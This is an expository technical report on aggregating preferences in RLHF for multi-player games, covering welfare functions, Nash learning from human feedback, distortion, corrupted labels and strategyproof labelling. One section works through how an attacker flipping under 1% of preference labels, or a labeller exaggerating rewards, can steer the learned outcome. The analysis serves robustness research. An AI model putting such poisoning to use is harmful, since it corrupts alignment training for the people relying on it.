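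Using the worst action as the zero has the same weakness as normalisation. In Ana and Ben's example, the zeros are 4.5 and 1, and B has the highest product. Adding the fourth policy lowers the zeros to 4 and −1, and A then has the highest product.

Zhong and colleagues' motivating example is also less convincing than the theorems. Half of a population values options X, Y and Z at 1, 0 and 0.9, while the other half values them at 0, 1 and 0.9. They argue that pooled labels can't distinguish the options, although Z would satisfy nearly everyone. This is true if the labels are noiseless, because they then split evenly on every pair. But under the Bradley–Terry model they assume, 59% of the pooled labels favour Z over X, and the same share favour Z over Y, so a single reward function fitted to them would correctly rank Z first. Pooling does fail in other cases, such as when the parties supply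 unequal numbers of labels.

A bigger problem arises when the model is extended to several steps. The extension multiplies the players' rewards at each step and adds up the products, instead of multiplying the players' total rewards. This penalizes taking turns. If a policy gives Ana 10 and Ben nothing at the first step, and the reverse at the second, both products are zero, so the policy scores 0. A policy that gives each of them 1 at both steps scores 2, although both players would get five times as much reward by taking turns.

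### When the players can still deviate

The parties in this model only receive rewards and don't act, so none of them can deviate. In a game, the players' freedom to act affects both the disagreement point and whether an agreement will last.

If Ana and Ben fail to agree in the prisoner's dilemma, they will presumably both defect, so the natural disagreement point is the equilibrium payoff of 1 each. The product then picks mutual cooperation, as do the sum and leximin. Chicken is harder because it has three equilibria. If Ana expects to dare while Ben yields, her disagreement payoff is 7, the most she can get, so she has no reason to negotiate. If they expect the equilibrium in which both randomise, each has a disagreement payoff of 4.67, and the product picks the outcome in which both yield and get 6. Choosing a disagreement point in chicken therefore still requires choosing an equilibrium.

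One way around this is to use the payoff that each player can guarantee whatever the other does. In Chicken, that is 2 for each player, and the product is again largest when both yield. But these guaranteed payoffs may poorly predict what would happen without an agreement. A learner that uses the payoffs at an equilibrium instead needs unilateral coverage of that equilibrium, data on the outcomes the players might agree to, and comparisons that link those outcomes to the equilibrium.

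Players may also break an agreement that maximises welfare, as they would with mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, if both players are supposed to yield, each would gain 1 by daring instead. The table compares some ways of dealing with this.

| Approach | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 3 each | 6 each | Players give up control of their actions |
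| Fines paid to the other player | 3 each, with a fine of at least 2 | 6 each, with a fine of at least 1 | Someone detects deviations and collects the fine |
| Best equilibrium with a mediator | 1 each | 5.25 each | Players trust the mediator's private instructions |
| Best equilibrium without a mediator | 1 each | 4.67 each | Players expect the same equilibrium |

Central control gives the best outcome and needs the least data under the utilitarian sum, since nobody has to know how much players would gain by deviating. It suits a company that runs all the agents in a warehouse, but it works less well for independent parties. Whoever holds control also chooses the welfare function, and a party that does badly under it may leave.

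Fines let the players keep control. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector who has to pay the other player 2 ends up with 3, the same as if both had cooperated. Neither player pays as long as both cooperate. Subsidies from an outside payer would cost at least 4 every round, which is exactly what mutual cooperation adds to the players' total. However, to set the fine, someone has to know how much the gains from deviating are worth in money, which preference labels don't show.

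Payments can also resolve the disagreement among the three rules. If Ana and Ben value money equally, they can choose policy A, which has a total of 11, and Ana can pay Ben 3.5. She then has 6.5 and he has 4.5, so both do better than under policy B. With a payment of 4.5, each would have 5.5, which both leximin and the product (with disagreement payoffs of 0) would select.

If nobody can enforce fines or contracts, the welfare function can only be used to choose among equilibria. In Chicken, the equilibrium in which both players randomise scores higher under all three rules than the two in which only one player dares (taking 0 as the disagreement payoff for the product). The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, but repeating the game can add better ones. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $p$ of another, and that both players will defect for ever once anyone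 has defected. Cooperating throughout earns $3/(1-p)$ on average, while defecting now earns $5 + p/(1-p)$. Cooperating is at least as good when $p$ is 1/2 or more, so mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium.

### Combining labels or combining rewards

This report has so far assumed that the learner fits each player's rewards first and combines them afterwards. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes both this order and its reverse. In the first, a model learns to predict how any given person would rate an outcome, and a welfare function combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample of people. In the reverse order, several people rank the same outcomes, a voting rule merges their rankings into one, and the learner fits a single reward function to the merged ranking.

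Merging the rankings first avoids comparing the players' scales, because it ignores how strongly they feel. That can leave too little information to choose. Ana ranks the three policies A, B, C and Ben ranks them C, B, A. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, gives each policy 2 points. If the dataset also contains C′, a near-copy of C that both players like slightly less, C gets 4 points and A and B get 3 each, so C wins only because the data included something similar to it. Recorded plays often resemble one another, so this could easily happen. The same problem affects a single reward function fitted to pooled labels, since the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options that resemble many others, but someone still has to decide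 how to measure similarity.

Pooling noisy labels has a related problem. Suppose one person prefers the first of two options by 5, and two others prefer the second by 1.08 each. Their pooled labels split evenly, as if all three were indifferent, even though the first option's total reward is higher by 2.84. Halpern and colleagues report a general limit for rules that are given only one comparison from each person. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise parameter $b$ is large, the best policy can have about $b/2$ times the total welfare of the policy the rule picks. The limit gets worse as labels become less noisy, because nearly noiseless labels carry little information about how strong a preference is.

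A single fitted reward function can even reverse a preference that everyone shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for rewards that are linear in fixed features. In a version of its example, option $a$ has features (2, 1), $b$ has (1, 1) and $c$ has (0, 0). Each option also has a near-copy, and $c'$, the copy of $c$, has features (−0.01, 0.005). Sixty per cent of voters prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, and the rest have the opposite order, but every voter prefers $c'$ to $c$. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a weight of about 0.27 to the first feature and almost none to the second. Since $c'$ has slightly less of the first feature, it gets a lower score than $c$. The unanimous preference hardly affects the fit because the two options have such similar features.

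This is a good argument for combining rewards after fitting. If every voter prefers $c'$ to $c$ and the learner has enough data to reproduce each voter's ranking, then each voter's fitted reward function puts $c'$ above $c$, and so does any sum of those functions, whatever their scales. Wrong scales can still lead to an unfair compromise between voters who disagree.

Ge and colleagues propose a different solution that keeps a single linear reward function and needs no common scale. Their rule scores each option by how many others it beats in a majority vote. It then fills a ranking from the top down, each time choosing the highest-scoring option that some linear reward function could put in that place without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule never reverses a unanimous preference, and it follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward function can do so. Ge and colleagues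 present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim that it trains better models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a more practical algorithm, which violates these two requirements less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit on both synthetic and real preference data.

Majority voting doesn't help Ana and Ben much, since a majority of two people is the same as unanimity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also notes that most work connecting alignment with social choice treats the options as unstructured. But the outcomes of a game are structured, because each player controls part of every outcome. A voting rule that ignores this can easily select an outcome that some player would immediately abandon.

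### Voting on the rules of the game

Players can also vote on the rules they play under instead of on outcomes. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which people played an online investment game for real money. Players received endowments, which could be unequal, and each decided how much to share with the group. A redistribution mechanism then divided the proceeds of the shared money among the players.

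One study used reinforcement learning to design a mechanism that a majority of players would vote for. The resulting mechanism partly made up for unequal starting endowments and penalised players who contributed little. It won the majority vote against a mechanism designed by people and was more popular than several standard schemes.

This approach avoids two of the difficulties above. Votes don't require a common scale of reward, and because people played under each mechanism before judging it, their votes reflected how everyone had responded to its incentives. The penalty for contributing little works like the fines in the prisoner's dilemma. But a majority vote counts a mild preference as much as a strong one, so a mechanism can win by helping most players slightly while badly hurting a few. The experiment also doesn't show whether people's play under the mechanism they preferred was an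 equilibrium.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest simulating collective decisions instead of holding real votes. A model would predict how a representative sample of people would rate several candidate responses from a chatbot, and a voting rule would pick the winner. They compare this to 2022 work in which Bakker and colleagues trained language models to find agreement among people with different views. According to Zhong and colleagues, the sum, the Nash product and leximin all produced similar average ratings in that work, and similar results for the participants who disagreed most. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the particular data, and the three rules would agree whenever one statement is acceptable to nearly everyone. Simulation is much cheaper than asking people to play and vote, but in a game the model would also have to predict how players would change their behaviour under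 each new rule.

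## What if the pooled preferences form a cycle?

Fitting one reward function to everyone's labels assumes that the group has a consistent ranking of the options. It may not have one, even if every member does. Suppose three people rank three chatbot answers:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Suppose two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function that matched these majorities would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives this example.

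If every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels gives all three answers the same score. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted model always reproduces each answer's average win rate. Here each answer wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, which averages 1/2, and equal scores reproduce that average. The model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is always two to one.

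The tie also depends on how often A, B and C each appear in the data. If A appears twice as often as B or C, the fit puts C highest, 0.17 above A and 0.34 above B. This happens because C beats A and is now compared with it more often, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Noisy labels weaken the cycle but don't remove it. Suppose each person values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer then beats the next with 53% of the pooled labels instead of 67%. But each answer's total reward is 3, so adding up the rewards gives a tie rather than a cycle. The cycle appears because pooling discards who gave each label. A learner that fits a separate reward function for each person and adds them up always gets a consistent ranking, though it has to assume that different people's rewards are on comparable scales. Cycles are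 therefore mainly a problem when a learner can't fit separate rewards, for example because thousands of anonymous users have each labelled one pair.

### Two policies competing for approval

Munos and colleagues replace the reward function with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. These probabilities don't have to fit any set of scores, so they can represent a cycle.

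Two policies then compete. Each produces an answer, and a random person picks the better one. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ wins, the solution is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The two win probabilities add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both sides choose from the same policies. Neither side has an advantage, so $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every other policy, and two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium. This solution is also called the von Neumann winner, after John von Neumann, whose 1928 theorem guarantees that it exists. Social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery.

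In the cycle, suppose one policy gives the three answers with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. The other policy's chance of winning depends on its answer:

$$A: \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p_B - p_C}{6}, \qquad B: \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p_C - p_A}{6}, \qquad C: \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p_A - p_B}{6}.$$

The first policy is unbeatable only if none of these exceeds 1/2. That requires $p_B \le p_C \le p_A \le p_B$, so all three probabilities must be 1/3.

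The von Neumann winner changes gradually as the population changes. Suppose the three people stand for three types of user, and the third type makes up 34% of the population and the others 33% each. The fitted reward is then slightly higher for A, so a policy that maximises it always answers A. If the second type has the extra 1% instead, that policy always answers B. The von Neumann winner barely changes, giving A, B and C with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34% in the first case.

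Randomising ensures that no rival policy beats the lottery more often than it loses to it, but the disagreement remains. Whichever answer the policy draws, two of the three people would have preferred a particular alternative, which is true of any choice in a cycle.

### Candidate policies are not the game's players

An equilibrium between candidate policies differs from an equilibrium between Ana and Ben. In Ana and Ben's game, a deviation changes one person's action, and that person's own reward determines whether they benefit. In the preference game, the people who supply the labels don't make any moves. A deviation replaces the whole policy, and the payoff is the share of people who prefer the result.

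The von Neumann winner can be far from a Nash equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In Ana and Ben's pooled labels, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection with 88% of the labels and beats either player's lone defection with 54%. Because it wins every comparison, the von Neumann winner assigns it probability 1. Yet mutual cooperation has the largest Nash gap of the four outcomes. The von Neumann winner is therefore a way of choosing an outcome for the group, like a voting rule, and doesn't show whether the players would stick to that outcome.

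Like other two-player constant-sum games, the preference game is easy to solve when there are few options. Language models can produce far too many answers to list, so solving the game for them requires a learning algorithm.

### The algorithm for language models

Munos and colleagues add a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\mu$, usually the model before preference training, because the preference model may be unreliable on unfamiliar answers. The first policy in the competition now maximises

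$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},$$

and the second minimises it. The KL divergence is zero when a policy equals the reference and grows as it moves away, while $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a positive $\beta$, the game has exactly one equilibrium. In the cycle, if the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% and $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium is about 47%, 17% and 35%. C gains because it beats A, which the reference policy favours.

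Their algorithm, Nash-MD, starts from the reference policy and repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current policy $\pi_t$ with the reference: $\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\beta}\, \mu(y)^{\eta_t\beta}$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size.
2. Calculate how often each answer would beat an answer drawn from the blend, $P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)$.
3. Shift probability towards the answers that win more often: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta_t P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}$.

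In the example, A, B and C win 50%, 43% and 57% of the time against the reference policy. A first step of size 1 moves their probabilities to 59.9%, 18.7% and 21.4%.

With step sizes $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, the distance between the equilibrium $\pi^*_\beta$ and the policy after $T$ steps satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}.$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps, however many possible answers there are. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, while many methods for such games only guarantee that the average of all past policies converges, which would mean storing many copies of a large model. But the theorem assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every answer, which a neural network doesn't have.

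The practical version samples one answer from the current model and another from an approximate blend, uses the preference model to compare them, and makes winning answers more likely. Munos and colleagues tried it on summarising text, with a larger language model as the judge. With a weight of 12.5% on the reference policy in the blend, the trained model beat a conventional reward-based model in 59.8% of comparisons. A model trained against the reference policy alone won 14.8%. The researchers warn that the comparison with the reward-based model isn't a fair test, because the two approaches relied on different learned models and they hadn't tuned each method's settings.

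### Adding more policies

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; not the Wu and colleagues who studied Stackelberg games) trains a policy against several opponents at once. In the main version, the opponents are earlier versions of the same model. In a second version, each player is a separate policy trained with its own reward model.

They trained a language model with nine billion parameters for three rounds, with labels from reward models instead of people. The table compares their results with those of DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and INPO, an earlier Nash method. A language model judged all three benchmarks. Results on the first two are win rates in per cent, and results on the third are scores out of 10.

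| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| Opponents are past versions | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |
| Opponents have different reward models (range over three policies) | 56.01–59.64 | 50.34–51.17 | 7.07–7.52 |

On AlpacaEval, the main version scored 53.32 with one player, 54.34 with two, 57.27 with three and 57.42 with four. Over three runs, it averaged 57.20 and INPO averaged 56.16, with standard deviations below 0.1, so its advantage was small but larger than the variation between runs.

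Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to better handling of inconsistent preferences, but this experiment can't show that, because a single reward model supplied all the labels in the main version. It gives each answer one score, so its preferences can't form a cycle. The extra players don't change the target either. In the theoretical update rule, a policy's payoff is its average win rate against its opponents, so competing against several copies of a policy is the same as competing against one. More likely, past versions make training steadier, as Wu and colleagues also suggest.

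The version with different reward models looks closer to Ana and Ben's situation, because the players have different preferences and the game is general-sum. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantee no longer applies. But the strategic interaction is weak. Apart from the penalty, a policy always improves its chance of winning by giving an answer its own reward model scores higher, whatever the others answer, whereas Ana's best café depends on where Ben goes. Benchmark scores also don't measure how much any policy could gain by deviating.

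### How much average reward a pooled method can lose

A policy that wins most comparisons may still give people less reward on average than another policy would. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average reward to the average reward a method achieves. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each person labels according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same noise parameter $b$.

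With unlimited data, the Nash method's distortion is

$$\frac{b/4}{\sigma(b) - 1/2} = \frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-b}}{1 - e^{-b}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The numerator is the largest change in a label's probability per unit of reward, which occurs when two options are nearly equal. The denominator is the average change over the range from 0 to 1. If the curve were a straight line, the two would be equal, and a policy that won half its comparisons with the best policy would match its average reward. Because the curve flattens, one large difference in reward changes the probability less than several small differences with the same total do together.

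The distortion is 1.08 at $b = 1$, 2.07 at $b = 4$ and 8 at $b = 16$. The experiments on human choice mentioned earlier put $b$ between 4 and 16, so in the worst case the Nash method might achieve from about half to an eighth of the best average reward.

No method can guarantee less distortion if each person provides only one label. Suppose $b = 4$ and 17% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values it at 0 and all others at 0.1. The labels then split evenly on every pair, so they don't reveal which answer is special. The special answer has an average reward of 0.17, compared with 0.083 for each of the others. A learner with many answers to choose from will almost certainly miss it and get about half the best possible average reward. Halpern and colleagues report this limit for rules that use only one comparison per person.

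Reward-based training can do worse. With no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference, its distortion is at least roughly $b$ when $b$ is large, twice that of the Nash method. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $b$. The following example, adapted from Gölz and colleagues' proof, has $b = 10$:

| Answer | Reward to 99.8% of people | Reward to the other 0.2% | Average reward | Win rate against the popular answer |
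|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.998 | – |
| Mediocre | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0998 | 0.11% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.20% |

If comparisons with the popular answer are more than about 500 times as common as direct comparisons between the other two, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the niche answer above the mediocre one. This doesn't matter if the policy can give the popular answer. But if the reference policy almost never gives it, and the limit prevents the trained policy from giving it much more often, reward-based training selects the niche answer, whose average reward is about 50 times lower than the mediocre answer's. The Nash method uses the direct comparison, which the mediocre answer wins 73% of the time.

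The example works only if the answers people compare differ greatly from the answers the policy can give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward-based training can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy. Still, their result is a reason to prefer the Nash method, regardless of how often real preferences form cycles.

### Minorities and strength of preference

A narrow majority can completely determine the von Neumann winner, even though the even split in the three-way cycle makes it look like a compromise. In the earlier choice among three policies, policy A gave Ana 10 and Ben 1, B gave them 6 and 4, and C gave them 4.5 each. With $b = 1$, their pooled labels favour A over B by 51.5% to 48.5% and A over C by 51.3% to 48.7%. The von Neumann winner is therefore A every time, the worst of the three for Ben.

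Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, offer a partial answer. Their method takes a list of possibly overlapping groups, such as age groups or parents. It keeps a separate lottery over answers for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. Each user's single label updates all of those lotteries. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion bound that the Nash method gives the whole population, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but small groups need a larger total sample.

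Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. For the worst-off of six groups, the best lottery was on average 1.28 times as good as the Nash method's choice, 1.12 times as good as serving coffees at random, and 1.08 times as good as the group-based method's choice. The worst-off group therefore did worse under the Nash method than under random choice. In a second study, with ratings generated by a language model, the ratios were 1.36 for the Nash method, 1.07 for the group-based method and 1.74 for random choice, which did much worse partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

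This remedy works because different people can drink different coffees, but Ana and Ben share one outcome. Protecting Ben therefore requires a rule such as leximin or the Nash product.

The other common objection is that counting wins ignores how strongly people feel. This can matter even when people agree and there is no cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and the policy must either always give the middle answer or give the worst answer two-thirds of the time and the best one otherwise. The second option has the higher average reward, 0.73, but the first wins 50.5% of comparisons between them.

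When users are anonymous and each gives one label, the method can be defended because no other has a better worst-case guarantee. That defense fails when the learner has many labels from each person and knows whose they are, as with Ana and Ben. If the learner also knows how noisy the labels are, it can fit a separate reward for each person and choose the outcome with the highest average reward.

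## What happens when labels are corrupted or players misreport?

A learner can limit the damage when a small share of its data is wrong, even if an attacker chose which entries to change. Deliberate misreporting by the players is harder to handle. A player can change the strategies the learner recommends to the others by misstating its preferences, and the Nash gap may not reveal the problem.

### A few wrong labels in the right place

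Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the whole dataset and then rewrites up to a share $\epsilon$ of its entries, where both the recorded plays and the labels can be changed. Ordinary label noise doesn't count towards $\epsilon$, because the Bradley–Terry model already includes some chance that a label favours the worse play.

Suppose a dataset of Ana and Ben's prisoner's dilemma has 10,000 pairs. Only 200 of them compare mutual defection with the outcome in which Ana alone cooperates, and the latter outcome appears in no other pair. About 146 of Ana's 200 honest labels favour defecting. If the attacker flips 92 of these, less than 1% of the dataset, only 54 will still favour defecting, as we would expect from honest labels if Ana gained 1 by cooperating. A learner that trusts the data will then return the outcome in which Ana cooperates and Ben defects, giving her 0 and him 5.

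No algorithm can undo this attack from the data alone, because the altered dataset could plausibly be an honest one. Games are especially vulnerable because an equilibrium depends on comparisons with unilateral deviations, and recorded play often contains few of them. Nika and colleagues' first theorem doesn't cover this example because it requires the dataset's coverage, measured by $\xi_R$, to be at least $5\epsilon$. Here $\xi_R$ is at most 0.02 and $5\epsilon$ is 0.046.

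### Trimming the data

Nika and colleagues' method first fits each player's rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood. It leaves out a fraction $\epsilon$ of the entries, choosing those entries and the reward weights together to make the remaining labels as probable as possible. A false label that contradicts a clear pattern is improbable, so it tends to be left out. The rest of the method resembles Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for minimising an upper bound on the Nash gap, but it estimates the players' values with a form of regression that resists outliers.

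The guarantee depends on the coverage of the data before the attack and on the kind of equilibrium:

| Goal | Coverage | Error due to corruption grows with | Value at $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Uniform | nearly $\epsilon$ | about 0.01 |
| Nash equilibrium | Unilateral | $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 0.1 |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Unilateral | $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus a computing error of $Hm^2/T$ | 0.1 |

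Here $H$ is the number of steps, $m$ the number of players and $T$ the number of rounds of computation. Every bound also includes a sampling error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs.

The square root appears because the likelihood is nearly flat around its peak. A small error in a player's rewards lowers the average log-likelihood by an amount proportional to the square of that error. An attacker who can shift the average by about $\epsilon$ can therefore hide an error of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With uniform coverage, the learner can estimate the weights more precisely. Nika and colleagues leave open whether any method could improve on the square root under unilateral coverage.

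The last column of the table leaves out the multipliers, which are large. In the full statement of the first theorem, the part of the error that comes from the rewards is proportional to

$$\frac{Hm}{\xi_R}\; e^{\,H + \sqrt{\log(m/2\delta\epsilon)}}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. This is exponential in the length of the game, a factor missing from the paper's summary of its bounds. Take two players, ten steps, 100 features, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Ignoring constants, the expression is about 69,000 even before dividing by $\xi_R$, which is below 1. The largest Nash gap that such a game allows is 400. The theorem also asks for about 33 million pairs.

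The exponential arises because large differences in return are hard to measure, and longer plays allow larger differences. When Ana compares the outcome where only she defects with the one where only Ben defects, flipping ten of her 1,000 labels lowers the estimated difference from 4.95 to 4.06. Flipping ten labels that compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection changes the estimate by only 0.09.

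The bound for unilateral coverage contains only powers of $H$. Weaker coverage shouldn't make long games easier, so either the first bound is looser than necessary or the second leaves something out. The second is also uninformative in this example because it comes to about 2,000, and $\epsilon$ would have to fall below 0.0004 to bring it under 400.

The algorithm for the unilateral case gives another reason for caution. It searches for the plausible rewards that make the Nash gap largest, which requires knowing how the gap changes with the rewards. Nika and colleagues approximate this by the difference in average features between the two policies that produced the recorded plays. As written, the approximation is the same for every player and does not change during the search. If both plays in each pair came from the same policy, the approximation would be zero and the search would make no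 progress, even if the data covered the game well.

Both algorithms for Nash equilibria must evaluate every joint policy, which is impractical. The version for coarse correlated equilibria (a weaker kind, which players can only opt out of in advance) replaces this search with Optimistic Hedge at each step of the game. Optimistic Hedge is a no-regret rule that counts the latest round twice, as a guess about the next one. Its error after $T$ rounds shrinks as $1/T$, so 4,000 rounds reduce it to 0.01 in the example. The robust estimation is still slow because the running time includes a term $(md)^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, where $d$ is the number of features. This term is about 40 billion here.

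The paper contains no experiments, so readers can't tell from it how much trimming helps in a game of realistic size. Nika and colleagues leave implementation to future work.

Real error rates may also be well above 1%. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from the context. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The errors were systematic, so collecting more labels from the same people would not average them out.

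### How a lie pays in Chicken

A strategic player does less damage than an arbitrary attacker, but knows which labels to change. Suppose Ana and Ben play Chicken again, and Ana labels as if a crash (both dare) were worth 3 to her instead of 0.

| | Ben yields | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ana yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ana dares | 7, 2 | **3** (true value 0), 0 |

In the reported game, daring is better for Ana whatever Ben does. Ben's best response is to yield, so the game has only one equilibrium, and Ana gets 7. With honest labels, she would have got 4.67 if the learner had chosen the equilibrium in which both players randomise.

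Ana lies mostly about one comparison, between a crash and the outcome in which only Ben dares. If she were honest, she would favour the crash in 12% of those labels, but she favours it in 73%. If crashes are rare in the recorded plays, she has to change only a small share of the dataset.

Robust estimation doesn't protect Ben, because the lie only affects which equilibrium the learner picks. Ana daring while Ben yields is also an equilibrium of the true game, so its Nash gap is zero and it satisfies the small-gap guarantee that Nika and colleagues prove.

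In effect, Ana has moved first. By misreporting, any player can make one of its actions look dominant so that the others respond to it, which helps whenever committing to that action would help. This doesn't help Ana in the prisoner's dilemma, because Ben defects whatever she does.

Lying also carries risks. If Ana claims that a crash is worth 1, daring no longer looks dominant. A learner that still picks the randomising equilibrium then has Ben yield half the time instead of two-thirds, because that makes Ana indifferent between daring and yielding under her reported rewards. Her true expected reward falls from 4.67 to 3.83. Choosing how to label is itself a game of Chicken, because if Ana and Ben both claim that a crash is worth 3, the learner makes both of them dare and each gets 0.

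### Exaggeration in group decisions

Similar incentives arise when a learner maximises a social welfare function. Policies A, B and C from the earlier example give Ana and Ben rewards of (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5). A learner that maximises the utilitarian sum chooses A, the worst of the three for Ben, and he can change that choice by overstating his rewards.

| Ben multiplies his rewards by | Reported totals for A, B, C | Policy chosen | Ben's true reward |
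|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 10, 9 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 12, 14, 13.5 | B | 4 |
| 4 | 14, 22, 22.5 | C | 4.5 |

Ben can change which policy is chosen without misstating which one he prefers. A learner that assumes a fixed amount of noise interprets more consistent labels as a stronger preference, so if Ben favours C over B in 88% of his labels instead of 62%, the learner infers rewards about four times as large. If Ana exaggerates in the same way and by the same factor, the choice returns to A.

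Under the Nash product, players gain by overstating their disagreement payoffs instead. If Ana falsely claims she could get 5 on her own, the chosen policy changes from B to A, and her reward rises from 6 to 10. If Ben claims 4 at the same time, no policy gives both of them more than they claim they could get alone, so the negotiation fails and both get 0.

A labeller can also gain by lying about a feature she doesn't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features and two labellers, each of whom values a different feature. Option $a$ has half a unit of each feature, and option $b$ has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both labellers are honest, their rewards sum to 1 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$, so the learner picks $a$. If the first labeller pretends to dislike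 the second feature as much as she likes the first, the reported total for $a$ drops to 0.5. The learner then picks $b$, which raises the first labeller's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

One such labeller can do great harm for a tiny gain. In a case adapted from their proof, ten people value an option at 0.99 each. An eleventh gets nothing from it and 0.01 from an alternative that is worthless to everyone else. If the learner accepts rewards of up to 10, she can make the alternative win by claiming it is worth 10 to her. The true total reward then falls from 9.9 to 0.01. This attack works against the pessimistic welfare maximisation of Zhong and colleagues, which has no defence against false reports however much data it gets.

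### What honesty costs

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people have no reason to lie. A rule is strategyproof if honest reporting is best for each person, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments or further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ labellers can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible welfare.

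The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must be a dictatorship. A more direct argument gives the same limit. Suppose each of $k$ people values only one option, and no two value the same one. Under a strategyproof rule, a person's chance of getting their option can't depend on how strongly they claim to want it, because they would claim whatever strength gave them the best chance. The chances add up to at most 1, so at least one person's chance is $1/k$ or less. If that person cares a great deal and the others hardly at all, the rule obtains only about $1/k$ of the achievable welfare, which is half for Ana and Ben. This is a worst case, and the loss is small when people roughly agree.

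*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes all strategyproof rules as giving each person their favourite from a menu of possible results, where the other people's reports determine the menu. One such rule, random dictatorship, draws a person at random and follows their preferences. Another holds a separate vote on each decision the system will face and counts only which side each person takes, so exaggeration has no effect.

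Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method uses medians in a similar way. It estimates each labeller's reward weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of those medians. Suppose three people give a feature weights of −1, 2 and 5. The median is 2, so the policy provides as much of the feature as possible. If the first person reports −100 instead, the median stays at 2, but the average becomes negative.

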